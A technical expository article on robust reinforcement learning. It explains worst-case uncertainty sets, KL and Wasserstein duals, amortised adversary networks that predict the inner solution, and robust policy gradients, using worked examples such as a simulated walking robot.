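# Learned Adversaries in Robust Policy Optimisation: Predicting Worst-Case Parameters Instead of Solving for Them

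## Robust policy training and the inner worst-case problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its rule for acting to collect more reward. For a physical machine, most of this practice happens in a simulator, where falls do no damage, but the simulator never matches the machine exactly. Robust policy optimisation addresses this mismatch by training against the worst environment in an allowed set, instead of against the simulator alone.

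Finding that worst environment is an optimisation problem nested inside the larger one, because the training algorithm has to identify the worst case before each update to the policy. Several recent methods train a neural network, called an amortised adversary, to output the worst case, or a number that determines it, in a single pass.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r, and moves to a next state s′. The transition model P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

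Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking robot, is a common benchmark. The state lists the robot's joint angles and velocities, the action is a set of motor torques, and the reward rises with forward speed. Kim and Sreenath (2026) used it as the main test of their method, RAPO, in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*. They scaled the robot's mass from 0.5 to 1.5 times the simulator's value, in steps of 0.1. With ordinary training, returns collapsed once the physical parameters left the familiar range of 0.8 to 1.2.

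The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. R(π, P) stands for the expected return of policy π under transition model P. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and it obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here the policy supplies a and the transition model supplies s′. A walking robot has too many states to store V in a table, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. The critic learns by regression towards targets of the form r + γV(s′).

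Policy gradient methods improve the policy by taking small steps in the direction that raises expected return. For each sampled action, the algorithm estimates an advantage A(s, a), which is how much better action a does than the policy's average from state s. The gradient is proportional to the average of A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s), so actions with positive advantage become more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the method RAPO builds on, adds a clipping rule that limits how far one update can move the policy.

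### The robust objective

Call the simulator's transition probabilities the nominal model. Robust training draws an uncertainty set 𝒫 of other models around it and looks for the policy whose worst return over that set is highest:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

The inner problem is the minimisation over models with the policy held fixed, and the outer problem is the maximisation over policies. Researchers often describe the pair as a game in which an adversary picks the model after seeing the policy. The policy's robust value is its return under the worst model in the set. For the robot, the set might contain every model produced by a mass between 0.5 and 1.5.

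The original motive was statistical. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction that traces the field back to 1973, considers an agent with a limited record of past transitions and builds the set of possible models from confidence intervals around the observed frequencies. If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, then with at least that probability the policy's real return is no lower than the worst-case return computed in training.

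Deep reinforcement learning mostly defines the uncertainty set differently, as a ball of radius ε around the nominal model. Distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p̂) under p, where p̂ is the nominal distribution and p the adversary's. Suppose that after some action the nominal model gives the robot a 90% chance of staying upright, worth 100, and a 10% chance of falling, worth 0, so the expected value is 90. With ε = 0.05, the adversary can raise the chance of a fall to at most about 20.7%, which lowers the expected value to about 79.

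In practice, ε is a tuning parameter. In *DR-SAC*, a robust version of the soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC) for learning from a fixed dataset, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) searched a grid of radii for each task and chose 0.5 for a swinging pendulum, 0.75 for a cart balancing a pole and 0.2 for a two-jointed arm. A radius chosen this way has no 95% guarantee. Theory gives limited help in choosing one. Kim and Sreenath prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the robust value is at most γ√(2ε)/(1 − γ)² below the nominal value. At γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00005.

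### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

For an arbitrary uncertainty set, the inner problem can be intractable even with the policy fixed. Grand-Clément proves this using a problem in which the agent has no choices. The adversary picks transitions on a graph to keep the agent away from the single rewarding state for as long as possible, and the best it could do is send the agent on a tour of every other state before returning. Deciding whether the worst-case return gets that low therefore means deciding whether such a tour exists, a classic NP-hard problem.

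Constraints that tie states together make the worst case hard to find. If one parameter, such as the robot's mass, affects transitions in every state, the adversary has to trade off harm in one state against harm in another. For example, a heavy body may be worst when the robot lifts a leg, while a light one may be worst when it pushes off.

(s,a)-rectangularity removes the ties. It is the assumption that the adversary chooses the next-state distribution separately for each state–action pair, so that a choice made at one pair puts no limit on the choice at any other. Formally, 𝒫 is a product of sets 𝒫(s, a), one for each pair. The minimum over whole models then splits into many small minimums, and the Bellman equation needs only one change:

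V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E[V(s′)] ]

This is the robust Bellman equation, with s′ in the inner expectation drawn from p. Kim and Sreenath credit the result to two 2005 papers, Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's paper on control with uncertain transition matrices. Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate value functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so repeated application converges to a single solution, the robust value. The same holds if a maximum over actions replaces the policy's average, and that version yields the best robust policy. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), much of the theory and many of the applications have focused on sets of this kind for such reasons. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity,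 keeps many of the same properties. It lets the adversary choose separately for each state but ties together the actions within a state.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that contractive robust Bellman operators do not exist for non-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément gives a more careful account. One can still write down the robust Bellman equation, and it still has a unique solution, but that solution need not be the robust value for the original set. For the robot, it would be the value against a stronger adversary that can make the body heavy at one step and light at the next.

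In the running example, a real robot keeps the same mass for a whole walk, so the rectangular worst case is a pessimistic approximation of the one an engineer cares about. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge that their own tests fix the physical parameters for each episode, and so measure generalisation to a shifted simulator rather than performance on the strict rectangular problem.

Assuming (s,a)-rectangularity also hides the benefit of memory. Grand-Clément describes a case with two candidate models, where action 1 leads to the rewarding state in one model and action 2 does in the other. The best policy without memory chooses between the actions at random every time and collects half the available reward. A policy with memory can choose at random once, observe which state it reaches, and collect all the reward from then on. A robot that can sense its own weight in the first few steps is in a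 similar position. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, memory gives no advantage because the policy can't learn anything about one state-action pair from what the adversary did at another, so a fixed rule from states to actions is already optimal.

### How often training meets the inner problem

Even with the split, the algorithm still has to solve every small problem. In a tabular problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions, one sweep of the robust Bellman equation solves 10,000 inner problems. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 460 sweeps to guarantee a hundredfold cut in the error, or 4.6 million solves. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that, despite the fast convergence, evaluating each operator "can still be prohibitive for practical use".

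With neural networks there are no sweeps, and the inner problem moves into the critic's targets. RAPO's training loop shows where it sits:

1. The current policy runs in the nominal simulator, and the algorithm stores the transitions.
2. For each stored state and action, the algorithm draws several possible next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters.
3. The critic assigns a value to each of these next states.
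4. The algorithm looks for the reweighting of the next states that gives the lowest average value within the KL limit. This is the inner problem.
5. The worst-case average takes the place of V(s′) in the critic's target, and PPO updates the policy with advantages computed from these targets.

Step 4 occurs once for every stored transition, so a run of a million transitions contains a million inner problems. The algorithm cannot reuse old solutions, because the worst case depends on the critic, which changes with every update. Methods that replay stored data must solve the inner problem even more often. Cui and colleagues train on mini-batches of 256 drawn from a dataset of a million transitions. If each item in a batch needs its own solution, a million gradient steps would require 256 million solutions.

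Cui and colleagues also timed the exact version, which calls a numerical solver for every state–action pair. On the pendulum task, 8,000 training steps took 260 minutes, while ordinary SAC completed 10,000 steps in 1.7 minutes. Assuming one solve per batch item, the exact run involved about two million inner problems at roughly 8 milliseconds each. Part of that time is due to the choice of solver. They used SciPy, a general-purpose Python library, and a routine that handled the whole batch at once on a graphics card should be much faster. The time a learned shortcut saves therefore depends partly on how efficiently the exact solver is implemented.

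### Amortisation

The shortcut takes its name, as Kim and Sreenath note, from variational inference. This is a family of statistical methods for models with hidden variables. Given a data point, the statistician would like to know the distribution of the hidden variables behind it, cannot compute it exactly, and so looks for the closest match within a simple family, say a bell curve with some mean and variance. The direct approach runs a separate optimisation for each data point to find its mean and variance. The amortised approach trains one network that takes in a data point and outputs both numbers. Training is expensive, but its cost spreads over every later use, and a new data point needs only one forward pass. The encoder of a variational autoencoder works like this. (Cui and colleagues happen to use one for a different purpose, to learn the nominal model from recorded data.)

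In robust training, the state–action pair corresponds to the data point and the solution of the inner problem to the mean and variance. The approach relies on similar pairs having similar worst cases. Kim and Sreenath give the example of a pendulum of uncertain mass. Where the policy applies large torques, the heavy versions are the ones likely to fail, and a network can learn this pattern across many states. The amortisation gap is the loss in the inner objective when the network's output misses the true optimum.

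An adversary network can output either a dual parameter or the perturbation itself. The dual parameter is the multiplier on the constraint that limits the uncertainty set. For a KL ball, it is a single non-negative number per state–action pair, and a formula then gives the worst-case distribution. RAPO's network, AdvNet, predicts this number. A network that outputs the perturbation itself, such as a push on the robot's torso, a falsified sensor reading or a changed mass, is called a primal adversary.

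A dual parameter can only reweight next states that the nominal model already produces. A deterministic simulator produces only one next state, leaving nothing to reweight, so RAPO needs a collection of simulators to supply some spread. A primal adversary can instead push the robot into states that the nominal model would never reach, but its limit is typically a maximum force or a parameter range, which has no direct link to a KL radius.

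Kim and Sreenath favour the dual route. They argue that methods which search over sampled models or train an adversarial agent can miss the worst model, since it may lie between the candidates. This objection partly applies to their own method, because reweighting the outputs of a finite collection of simulators cannot produce an outcome that none of them produces. They respond with a theorem showing that the error from using a finite collection of K simulators shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

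With either kind of output, the policy trains against a prediction of the worst case. A good prediction preserves the robust objective and avoids most of the inner loop's computation, but a poor one may train the policy against the wrong adversary while the training curves look normal. What does robust training gain and lose when a network predicts the inner solution instead of an algorithm solving for it?

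## The dual parameter: what a network would have to predict

For a KL ball, the network needs to predict only one number per state–action pair, because the worst-case distribution always has the same exponential form and only its sharpness differs between pairs.

### Deriving the dual

Fix one state–action pair. Let p̂ be its nominal next-state distribution and V the value of the next state according to the current critic. The inner problem is to minimise E_p[V] over all distributions p with KL(p ‖ p̂) ≤ ε. The usual approach replaces the limit with a price β ≥ 0 on each unit of divergence beyond ε:

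L(p, β) = E_p[V] + β (KL(p ‖ p̂) − ε)

For any p inside the ball, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at most E_p[V]. Minimising L over all distributions therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case expectation for every β ≥ 0. The dual problem is to find the β that makes this bound as high as possible.

For a fixed β, the minimisation has an explicit answer. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero, with a constant μ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, gives V(x) + β(1 + log(p(x)/p̂(x))) + μ = 0. Solving for p(x), and writing η for 1/β, gives

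p_η(x) = p̂(x) exp(−ηV(x)) / E[exp(−ηV)]

where the expectation is under p̂. This reweighting is exponential tilting. At η = 0 it leaves the nominal distribution alone. As η grows, each unit of lost value multiplies an outcome's relative weight by e^η. Putting p_η back into L leaves a function of one variable:

φ(η) = −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η

The worst-case expectation equals the supremum of φ over η > 0. (Readers who check this against Kim and Sreenath should know that their appendix uses η first for the price and then, a line later, for its inverse.)

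The argument above shows only that φ(η) is a lower bound. Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proved that the largest of these bounds equals the worst-case value for both discrete and continuous distributions, provided the tail of bad outcomes is light. If the tail is heavy, the worst-case value is minus infinity however small ε is. The condition holds here because bounded rewards and discounting keep V bounded. Cui and colleagues base DR-SAC on this theorem, written in terms of β.

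The slope of φ identifies the best η:

φ′(η) = (ε − KL(p_η ‖ p̂)) / η²

φ rises while the tilted distribution is inside the ball and falls once it is outside. At the peak η*, the divergence equals ε, so the adversary uses its whole budget.

In finance, the same supremum is a risk measure called the entropic value-at-risk, at level α = exp(−ε). *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) defines it so that α = 1 gives the average and α = 0 gives the lowest possible value. On this scale, the radius of 0.5 that DR-SAC used for the pendulum corresponds to a level of about 0.61, while a level of 0.05 would need a radius of about 3.

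### A worked example

Suppose V is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and ε = 0.1. Tilting changes the probability that V = 1 to 1/(1 + e^η). The divergence reaches 0.1 at η* ≈ 0.943, where this probability is about 0.280. This is also the expectation of V, so the robust value is about 0.280, compared with a nominal value of 0.5 and a hard minimum of 0.

| η | Tilted chance of V = 1 | KL divergence | φ(η) |
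| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.001 | −0.51 |
| 0.472 (half of η*) | 0.384 | 0.027 | 0.230 |
| 0.943 (η*) | 0.280 | 0.100 | 0.280 |
| 1.887 (twice η*) | 0.132 | 0.304 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | 0.059 |

Halving or doubling η* costs about the same. Further out, the two sides behave very differently. As η goes to zero, φ falls to minus infinity, and as η goes to infinity it only sinks to the minimum of V. Rewriting the dual as

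φ(η) = E_{p_η}[V] + (KL(p_η ‖ p̂) − ε) / η

shows why. When η is too small, the tilted distribution leaves most of the budget unspent, and the formula subtracts the unspent part multiplied by 1/η, which has no limit. At η = 0.1 this subtracts 0.99 from an expected value of 0.475. The result is a valid lower bound and a useless one, since V is never negative. When η is too large, the adversary has overspent, but the worst it can do is pick the bad outcome every time.

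Every φ(η) is a lower bound, so a wrong prediction of η can only make the critic's target too pessimistic, as long as the expectation inside the logarithm is accurate.

### Solving for η* exactly

The divergence of the tilted distribution never decreases as η grows. Its derivative is η · Var(V), where the variance is taken under p_η, and is positive unless all possible next states have the same value. Finding η* therefore means finding where an increasing curve crosses ε.

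Bisection finds η* by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For the coin, the interval starts as 0 to 4. The divergence is 0.328 at the midpoint 2 and 0.111 at 1, both too high, so η* lies below 1. It is 0.030 at 0.5 and 0.066 at 0.75, both too low, so after four steps η* lies between 0.75 and 1. Twenty steps narrow the interval to about four millionths. *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives the computation needed for accuracy ξ as order N log(1/ξ) for N possible next states, so each further decimal place takes the same few steps.

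Bisection needs a starting interval. Cui and colleagues show that β* is at most V_max/ε when values lie between 0 and V_max, so η* is at least ε/V_max, or 0.1 for the coin. There is no corresponding upper bound on η*, so a solver can double its guess until the divergence exceeds ε, though in some cases described below it never does.

Newton's method uses the slope as well:

η ← η − (KL(p_η ‖ p̂) − ε) / (η · Var(V))

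Starting from η = 1, the first step gives 0.944 and the second matches η* to five decimal places. The method is much less reliable when it starts further from η*. At η = 10, the tilted coin almost always shows 0, so the variance is close to zero and an unguarded step jumps to about −1,300. Kim and Sreenath therefore recommend keeping η positive and damping the step when the variance is small.

Training replaces the expectation with an average over m sampled next states, so even a perfect solver is exact only for its sample. Taking the logarithm of this average biases the result upwards, towards optimism. In the coin example with m = 2, the solver returns 1 when both samples are 1 (a quarter of the time), 0 when both are 0 (another quarter), and 0.280 otherwise. The average is 0.39, above the true 0.280. With m = 1 there is nothing to reweight, so the average is 0.5, the nominal value. This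 is why learning from one recorded next state per pair needs special treatment. Kim and Sreenath suggest using larger samples or subtracting a margin that shrinks as 1/√m.

### Concave in β, only single-peaked in η

As a function of the multiplier β, the dual is −β log E[exp(−V/β)] − βε. For each fixed p, L(p, β) is a straight line in β. The dual is the minimum of these lines at each β, so it is concave. Changing the variable from β to η = 1/β preserves the single peak but not the concavity.

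Kim and Sreenath's appendix says that φ is strictly concave in η. This is a mistake. Their expression for the second derivative is correct:

φ″(η) = −2(ε − KL(p_η ‖ p̂)) / η³ − Var(V) / η

However, the first term turns positive when the divergence exceeds ε, and beyond η* it can outweigh the second. For the coin at η = 5, the divergence is 0.653 and the variance is 0.0066, so φ″ is about +0.0075 and φ is not concave there. The values in the table also suggest this, because φ flattens out towards the minimum of V, whereas a concave function that has started to fall must keep falling at least as steeply.

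The mistake does little harm to the case for predicting η. The maximiser is still unique wherever it is finite, because the divergence is still increasing, and bisection needs nothing more. (Kim and Sreenath's estimate of the value lost from a wrong η also uses the second derivative and needs more care.)

The choice of variable does matter when a network is trained by gradient steps on the dual. The coin's φ has a slope of about 9.9 at η = 0.1 and about −0.006 at η = 10, so a network whose outputs had drifted very high would get almost no gradient to bring them back. The slope in β is KL(p_η ‖ p̂) − ε, which is 0.59 at the same point, β = 0.1. DR-SAC's network outputs β and RAPO's outputs η, so the two designs differ in this respect, although neither paper tests the effect.

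### Why each state–action pair has its own η*

For small η, the logarithm in the dual expands into the mean μ of V minus half of η times its variance σ², plus smaller terms. Keeping only those two gives

φ(η) ≈ μ − ησ²/2 − ε/η

This approximation peaks at η = √(2ε)/σ, where it equals μ − σ√(2ε). When V is normally distributed, the higher terms vanish and the formula is exact. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the equivalent multiplier, 1/η = σ/√(2ε), for that case. The formula is also a decent guide for other distributions. For the coin, where σ = 0.5, it gives an η of 0.894 and a robust value of 0.276, compared with exact values of 0.943 and 0.280.

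So η* is roughly inversely proportional to the spread of next-state values, and that spread varies widely within one task. When a walking robot is in mid-stride, σ may be 0.1, because nearly every plausible next state is equally good. When it is about to land on the edge of its foot, σ might be 20. With ε = 0.1, the network should output about 4.5 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

The target also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every value by 100 divides η* by 100. For the earlier robot with a 10% chance of falling, where staying upright was worth 100, η* is about 0.0085. During training, the critic's values may start near zero and grow into the hundreds, so the right η at a given pair can change a hundredfold while the physics stays the same.

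Using one η everywhere would avoid all this, but it would change the problem. It fixes the penalty per unit of KL divergence and lets the amount of divergence vary, so the adversary makes large changes where values are spread out and almost none where they are similar. Because η is fixed, the term ε/η is constant and can be dropped, which leaves the entropic risk measure of classical risk-sensitive control. That objective is reasonable, but it no longer limits the KL divergence to ε at each state-action pair.

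There are two ways for η* to become infinite. The first is for every next state to have the same value c. Then φ(η) = c − ε/η, which rises towards c but never reaches a maximum. With a single deterministic simulator, this is true of every pair. The second is for the worst outcome to be very likely already. Hu and Hong prove that β* = 0, and hence η* = ∞, exactly when the lowest value is finite and has nominal probability of at least exp(−ε), which is about 90.5% at ε = 0.1. At or above this threshold, the adversary can move all the remaining probability to the worst outcome and stay within budget.

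Kim and Sreenath overlook the second case in their appendix, where they say that the divergence grows without limit as η increases. For the coin, it levels off at log 2, or about 0.693, so for any larger ε, no finite η makes the divergence reach ε. Their claim is right only if the lowest value has nominal probability zero, as with a continuous distribution. They do allow for boundary solutions elsewhere, and in practice they restrict η to a fixed range.

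When the spread σ is tiny, η* is hardest to determine, but its exact value also matters least. The robust value is then within about σ√(2ε) of the mean, and any sufficiently large η gives nearly the right value. A typical η is not large enough, because the subtracted term ε/η does not shrink with the spread.

Away from these extremes, η* is smooth enough for a network to learn. If the spread is nonzero and both p̂ and V vary smoothly with the state and action, then η* also does so locally, by the implicit function theorem. The smoothness condition is restrictive for a walking robot, because foot contacts change the dynamics abruptly, and a fall also becomes likely at these moments.

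### Why the adversary cannot simply take the minimum

Kim and Sreenath explain why the lowest value among m sampled next states is not the solution to the inner problem, although it would be much simpler to compute, with no η to find. Each sample has nominal weight 1/m, and moving all the weight onto one of them produces a divergence of log m. The minimum is therefore allowed only if ε is at least log m.

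The radii in use are far below log m. RAPO's sensitivity tests drew between m = 4 and m = 32 next states, so log m ranged from 1.39 to 3.47. The largest of the three DR-SAC radii given earlier, 0.75, would permit the hard minimum over at most two samples.

The hard minimum also makes the amount of pessimism depend on the sample size. For a normally distributed V, the lowest of 16 draws is on average about 1.77σ below the mean, and the lowest of 32 about 2.07σ, so an engineer who doubled the sample to get a better estimate would end up training against a harsher adversary. The KL worst case at ε = 0.1 is 0.45σ below the mean, and matching the 16-draw minimum would take a radius of about 1.56. With exponential tilting, ε fixes the worst case, and extra samples improve the estimate of it.

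### Total variation gives a threshold instead

The exponential form is specific to KL. RFQI, an offline method from *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022), uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A ball of radius ρ lets the adversary move up to ρ of the probability to any states, including those the nominal model never reaches. The general dual contains the lowest value over all states, which is impractical to compute with a neural network, so Panaganti and colleagues assume a fail state worth 0, such as a robot that has collapsed and cannot get up. The worst-case expectation is then the maximum over t of (1 − ρ)t − E[max(t − V, 0)]. They also call the dual parameter η, but it is a threshold on the value scale, written t here. An optimal t is the value below which a share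 1 − ρ of the nominal outcomes fall, and the adversary replaces the outcomes above it with failure. For the coin with ρ = 0.1, the best threshold is 1 and the robust value is 0.4. The objective is concave and, with finitely many next states, piecewise linear in t. If the next state is certain, so that V is always c, the best threshold is still finite, at t = c, and the robust value is (1 − ρ)c, whereas a KL adversary could do nothing. The expression is also linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed t.

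## Robust policy gradients with an exact inner loop

Bisection finds the worst-case distribution at each state–action pair. To improve the policy, training also needs the gradient of the robust return,

F(θ) = min over P in 𝒫 of R(π_θ, P)

with respect to the policy's parameters θ. The worst model P* itself depends on θ, since different policies have different weaknesses, so it looks as though the algorithm must differentiate the adversary's choice as well. The envelope theorem, known in this min–max setting as Danskin's theorem, makes that unnecessary.

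### The envelope theorem

Suppose that 𝒫 is compact, that the gradient of R in θ varies continuously with θ and P, and that only one model P* attains the minimum. Then

∇F(θ) = ∇_θ R(π_θ, P*), with P* held fixed

To see why, move θ a small distance h. The adversary can still choose the old worst model, P*, so the change in F is at most the change in return under P*. It could also have chosen the new worst model before the move, so the change in F is at least the change in return under that model. As h shrinks, the new worst model approaches P*, and the two bounds have the same slope.

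The ordinary policy gradient theorem supplies the right-hand side:

∇F(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A*(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

A* is the advantage under P*, and a is drawn from the policy. The state s is drawn from d*, the discounted visitation distribution under P*, which gives each state the weight (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(s_t = s). An agent trained in the worst-case model would follow this same gradient. The gradient has no term for the adversary's reaction, but the values and the visits must both come from P*. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that a 2020 derivation mistakenly used ordinary action values in place of robust ones.

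### When several models tie for worst

For example, a robot's policy might have one parameter θ between 0 and 1, the stiffness of its legs, and earn 10θ with a heavy body and 10(1 − θ) with a light one. The heavy body is worse when θ is below 0.5, so the gradient of the worst-case return F is +10 there, and the light body is worse above 0.5, where the gradient is −10. At θ = 0.5 the robot earns 5 with either body, and F has a kink.

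Danskin's theorem still gives the slope in any direction r as the smallest value of r · ∇_θ R(π_θ, P) over all the models P that tie for worst. At the kink this slope is −10 whether θ goes up or down, so θ = 0.5 gives the best policy. An algorithm that uses whichever worst model its solver finds gets a gradient of +10 or −10. With a step size of 0.01, it keeps jumping 0.1 away from the optimum and back. Ties like this are to be expected, because raising the lowest of several returns tends to bring them level.

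KL balls are less prone to the problem because the KL divergence is strictly convex, so the tilted distribution is the only minimiser wherever η* is finite. Ties can still occur where η* is infinite, for example when all next states have equal values that would change by different amounts if the policy changed.

### Closed-form worst cases

Wang and Zou chose an uncertainty set that makes the inner problem trivial. In an R-contamination set, the nominal model supplies the next state with probability 1 − κ, and the adversary picks any state it likes with probability κ. (They write R for this probability and minimise costs. The formulas here use κ and rewards.) The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value, so

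V(s) = E[ r + γ(1 − κ) V(s′) ] + γκ · min V

The worst-case model is therefore the nominal one with occasional jumps to the worst state, and the policy gradient splits into two parts. One part uses nominal rollouts from the usual starting states, and the other uses nominal rollouts from the worst state, weighted by γκ/(1 − γ). Every rollout stops with probability 1 − γ + γκ at each step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, rollouts last about nine steps, and the second part carries 91% of the total weight.

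Wang and Zou prove convergence to the best robust policy for finite problems in which the policy is a table of action probabilities. To get a rate, they replace the minimum with a smooth approximation. The method then needs on the order of 1/δ³ policy steps to come within δ of the best return, compared with 1/δ² without robustness. Their actor-critic version, which estimates everything from samples, needs on the order of 1/δ⁷ of them.

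In tests on small random problems and on Taxi, a grid-world benchmark, the robust policy gradient method had better worst-case returns than ordinary policy gradients. On Taxi it also clearly beat RARL, which trains a second agent as the adversary.

However, the set has a serious weakness. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, state that a robust problem of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary one with a smaller discount factor. In the equation above, the term γκ · min V is the same for every state, so V equals U + γκ/(1 − γ) · min U, where U is the ordinary value with discount factor γ(1 − κ). In a finite problem, one policy maximises U at every state, and that policy also maximises V. In the example, robust training amounts to lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.891, which cuts the planning horizon from about 100 steps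 to nine. This makes the agent short-sighted, which is not what an engineer means by robust. Wang and Zou did not use ordinary training at the lower discount factor as a baseline.

*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* has a closed form for a richer family, rectangular sets that limit the ℓp norm of the deviation from the nominal probabilities. Let P̂ be the matrix of nominal state-to-state probabilities under the policy, and D₀ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ the matrix of expected discounted visits. The worst-case matrix is P̂ − bkᵀ. The vector k is a single pattern of shifts from high-value to low-value states, and b sets how strongly it applies in each state. The worst-case visits are then

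D₁ = D₀ − γ D₀bkᵀD₀ / (1 + γ kᵀD₀b)

For S states, computing D₁ from scratch takes order S³ operations, while this correction takes order S². But because k is the same everywhere, the formula can subtract probability from next states that the nominal model never reaches. It gives valid probabilities only when the radius is small and the nominal model spreads its probability widely, which a walking robot's simulator does not do. The paper also leaves open how to get an unbiased estimate of the worst-case visits from sampled transitions.

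### The double loop

Without a closed form, the algorithm can solve the inner problem numerically before each policy update. Wang, Ho and Petrik's method, DRPG, repeats two steps:

1. Find a model P_t whose return is within a tolerance τ_t of the worst case for the current policy.
2. Take an ordinary policy gradient step under P_t, and project the result back onto valid action probabilities.

The tolerance shrinks by at least a factor of γ at each iteration, so early updates take little computation and later ones are accurate. For a finite problem with a tabular policy, DRPG comes within δ of the best robust return in on the order of 1/δ⁴ policy steps.

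F is neither convex nor concave and has kinks, so the proof of this guarantee uses a smoothed version of F, its Moreau envelope. It shows that the gap to the best policy is at most a constant times the size of the envelope's gradient, so any point where that gradient vanishes is a global optimum. The constant includes the largest ratio between how often some policy and model visit a state and how often episodes start there, so it is finite only if episodes sometimes start in every state. A robot that always starts upright does not meet this condition. Wang and Zou's guarantee has a similar condition.

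The outer loop works for any compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not, but the inner problem can be NP-hard without rectangularity. For rectangular sets, Wang and colleagues offer two inner solvers. One repeats the robust Bellman equation. The other follows the gradient of the return with respect to the transition probabilities, and they prove that it needs at most

32γS³AD² / ((1 − γ)⁶ τ²)

steps, where A is the number of actions and D ≥ 1 is the ratio described above. For 10 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 1 on a scale that runs to 100, the bound is at least 1.6 × 10¹⁷ steps. It also fits badly with the shrinking tolerance: about 460 policy steps tighten τ a hundredfold, which raises the bound ten-thousandfold. The Bellman solver fits much better. Each sweep cuts its error by a factor of γ, which is also the required tightening, so each policy step adds about one sweep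 to the inner loop.

Wang and colleagues tested DRPG on random problems of three sizes, with 50 instances of each. Its error against the exact robust solution fell to zero, as the theory predicts. They computed that exact solution with robust value iteration, so these problems could be solved without a policy gradient method.

For larger problems they propose a restricted adversary. In reward terms, it has the form

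p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p̂(s′ | s, a) · exp(−wᵀφ(s′) / λ(s, a))

where φ(s′) is a vector of state features. This is exponential tilting, with the linear estimate wᵀφ(s′) as the value and λ(s, a) as the temperature β. It is a close relative of RAPO's adversary, except that λ is a table with one entry per state–action pair where RAPO has a network. The limit applies to the distance of w and λ from reference values, so it no longer corresponds to a KL radius. On an inventory problem, policies trained this way had a much better worst-case cost than non-robust ones.

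*Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) later extended the global guarantee to softmax policies, which are closer to what neural networks output. Wang and colleagues had kept the loops separate because interleaved updates, though fast, tend to oscillate. However, the method in *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reaches the global optimum with order 1/δ⁴ complexity, and it converged faster and more steadily than the double loop in the paper's experiments. The analysis does not yet cover noisy gradients or neural networks, the conditions under which amortised adversaries operate.

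### Wasserstein balls

Unlike a KL adversary, a Wasserstein adversary can move next states as well as reweight them, so it can change transitions even when the simulator is deterministic. Its budget limits the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance (raised to a power q). *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) derives a policy gradient for this adversary in problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

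The inner problem again has a dual with a single multiplier, λ:

max over λ ≥ 0 of { E[ min over y of ( V(y) + λ‖x′ − y‖^q ) ] − λε^q }

Here x′ is a nominal next state, and V includes any reward that depends on the next state reached. For a given λ, the adversary moves each x′ to the point y*(x′) that maximises the drop in value minus λ times the distance moved.

In one of their test problems, the state is the number of heads in a toss of ten coins, and the agent bets that the next toss will have more heads or fewer, or abstains. It wins 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong or the number stays the same. Suppose the last toss showed four heads and one round remains. With fair coins, betting on "more" earns 0.25 on average. With q = 1 and a radius of 0.5, the adversary can change every five-head result and many six-head results to four heads. This lowers the average to −0.50, so the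 robust agent abstains.

If λ* and y* are unique, the gradient obeys a recursion that runs backwards in time:

∇V_t(x) = E[ G_t(x, a) ∇ log π_t(a | x) + ∇V_{t+1}(y*(x′)) ]

G_t is the robust action value. Unrolled, the recursion gives the same robust policy gradient as before, in finite-horizon form. The algorithm starts at the last step and works back:

1. Draw several next states from the nominal model, and search for the λ with the highest dual value. That value is the estimate of G_t.
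2. Fit a value network to G_t.
3. Move each sampled next state x′ to y*(x′).
4. Fit a second network to the right-hand side of the recursion, so that it outputs the whole gradient ∇V_t(x).
5. At t = 0, average this gradient over the starting states and update the policy.

Step 4 makes the method hard to scale, because the second network needs one output for every policy parameter. The coin game has 330 parameters, while even a small neural policy may have 5,000. Step 3 is also hard to scale, because searching for y* is easy with 11 states but much harder over a robot's joint angles and velocities.

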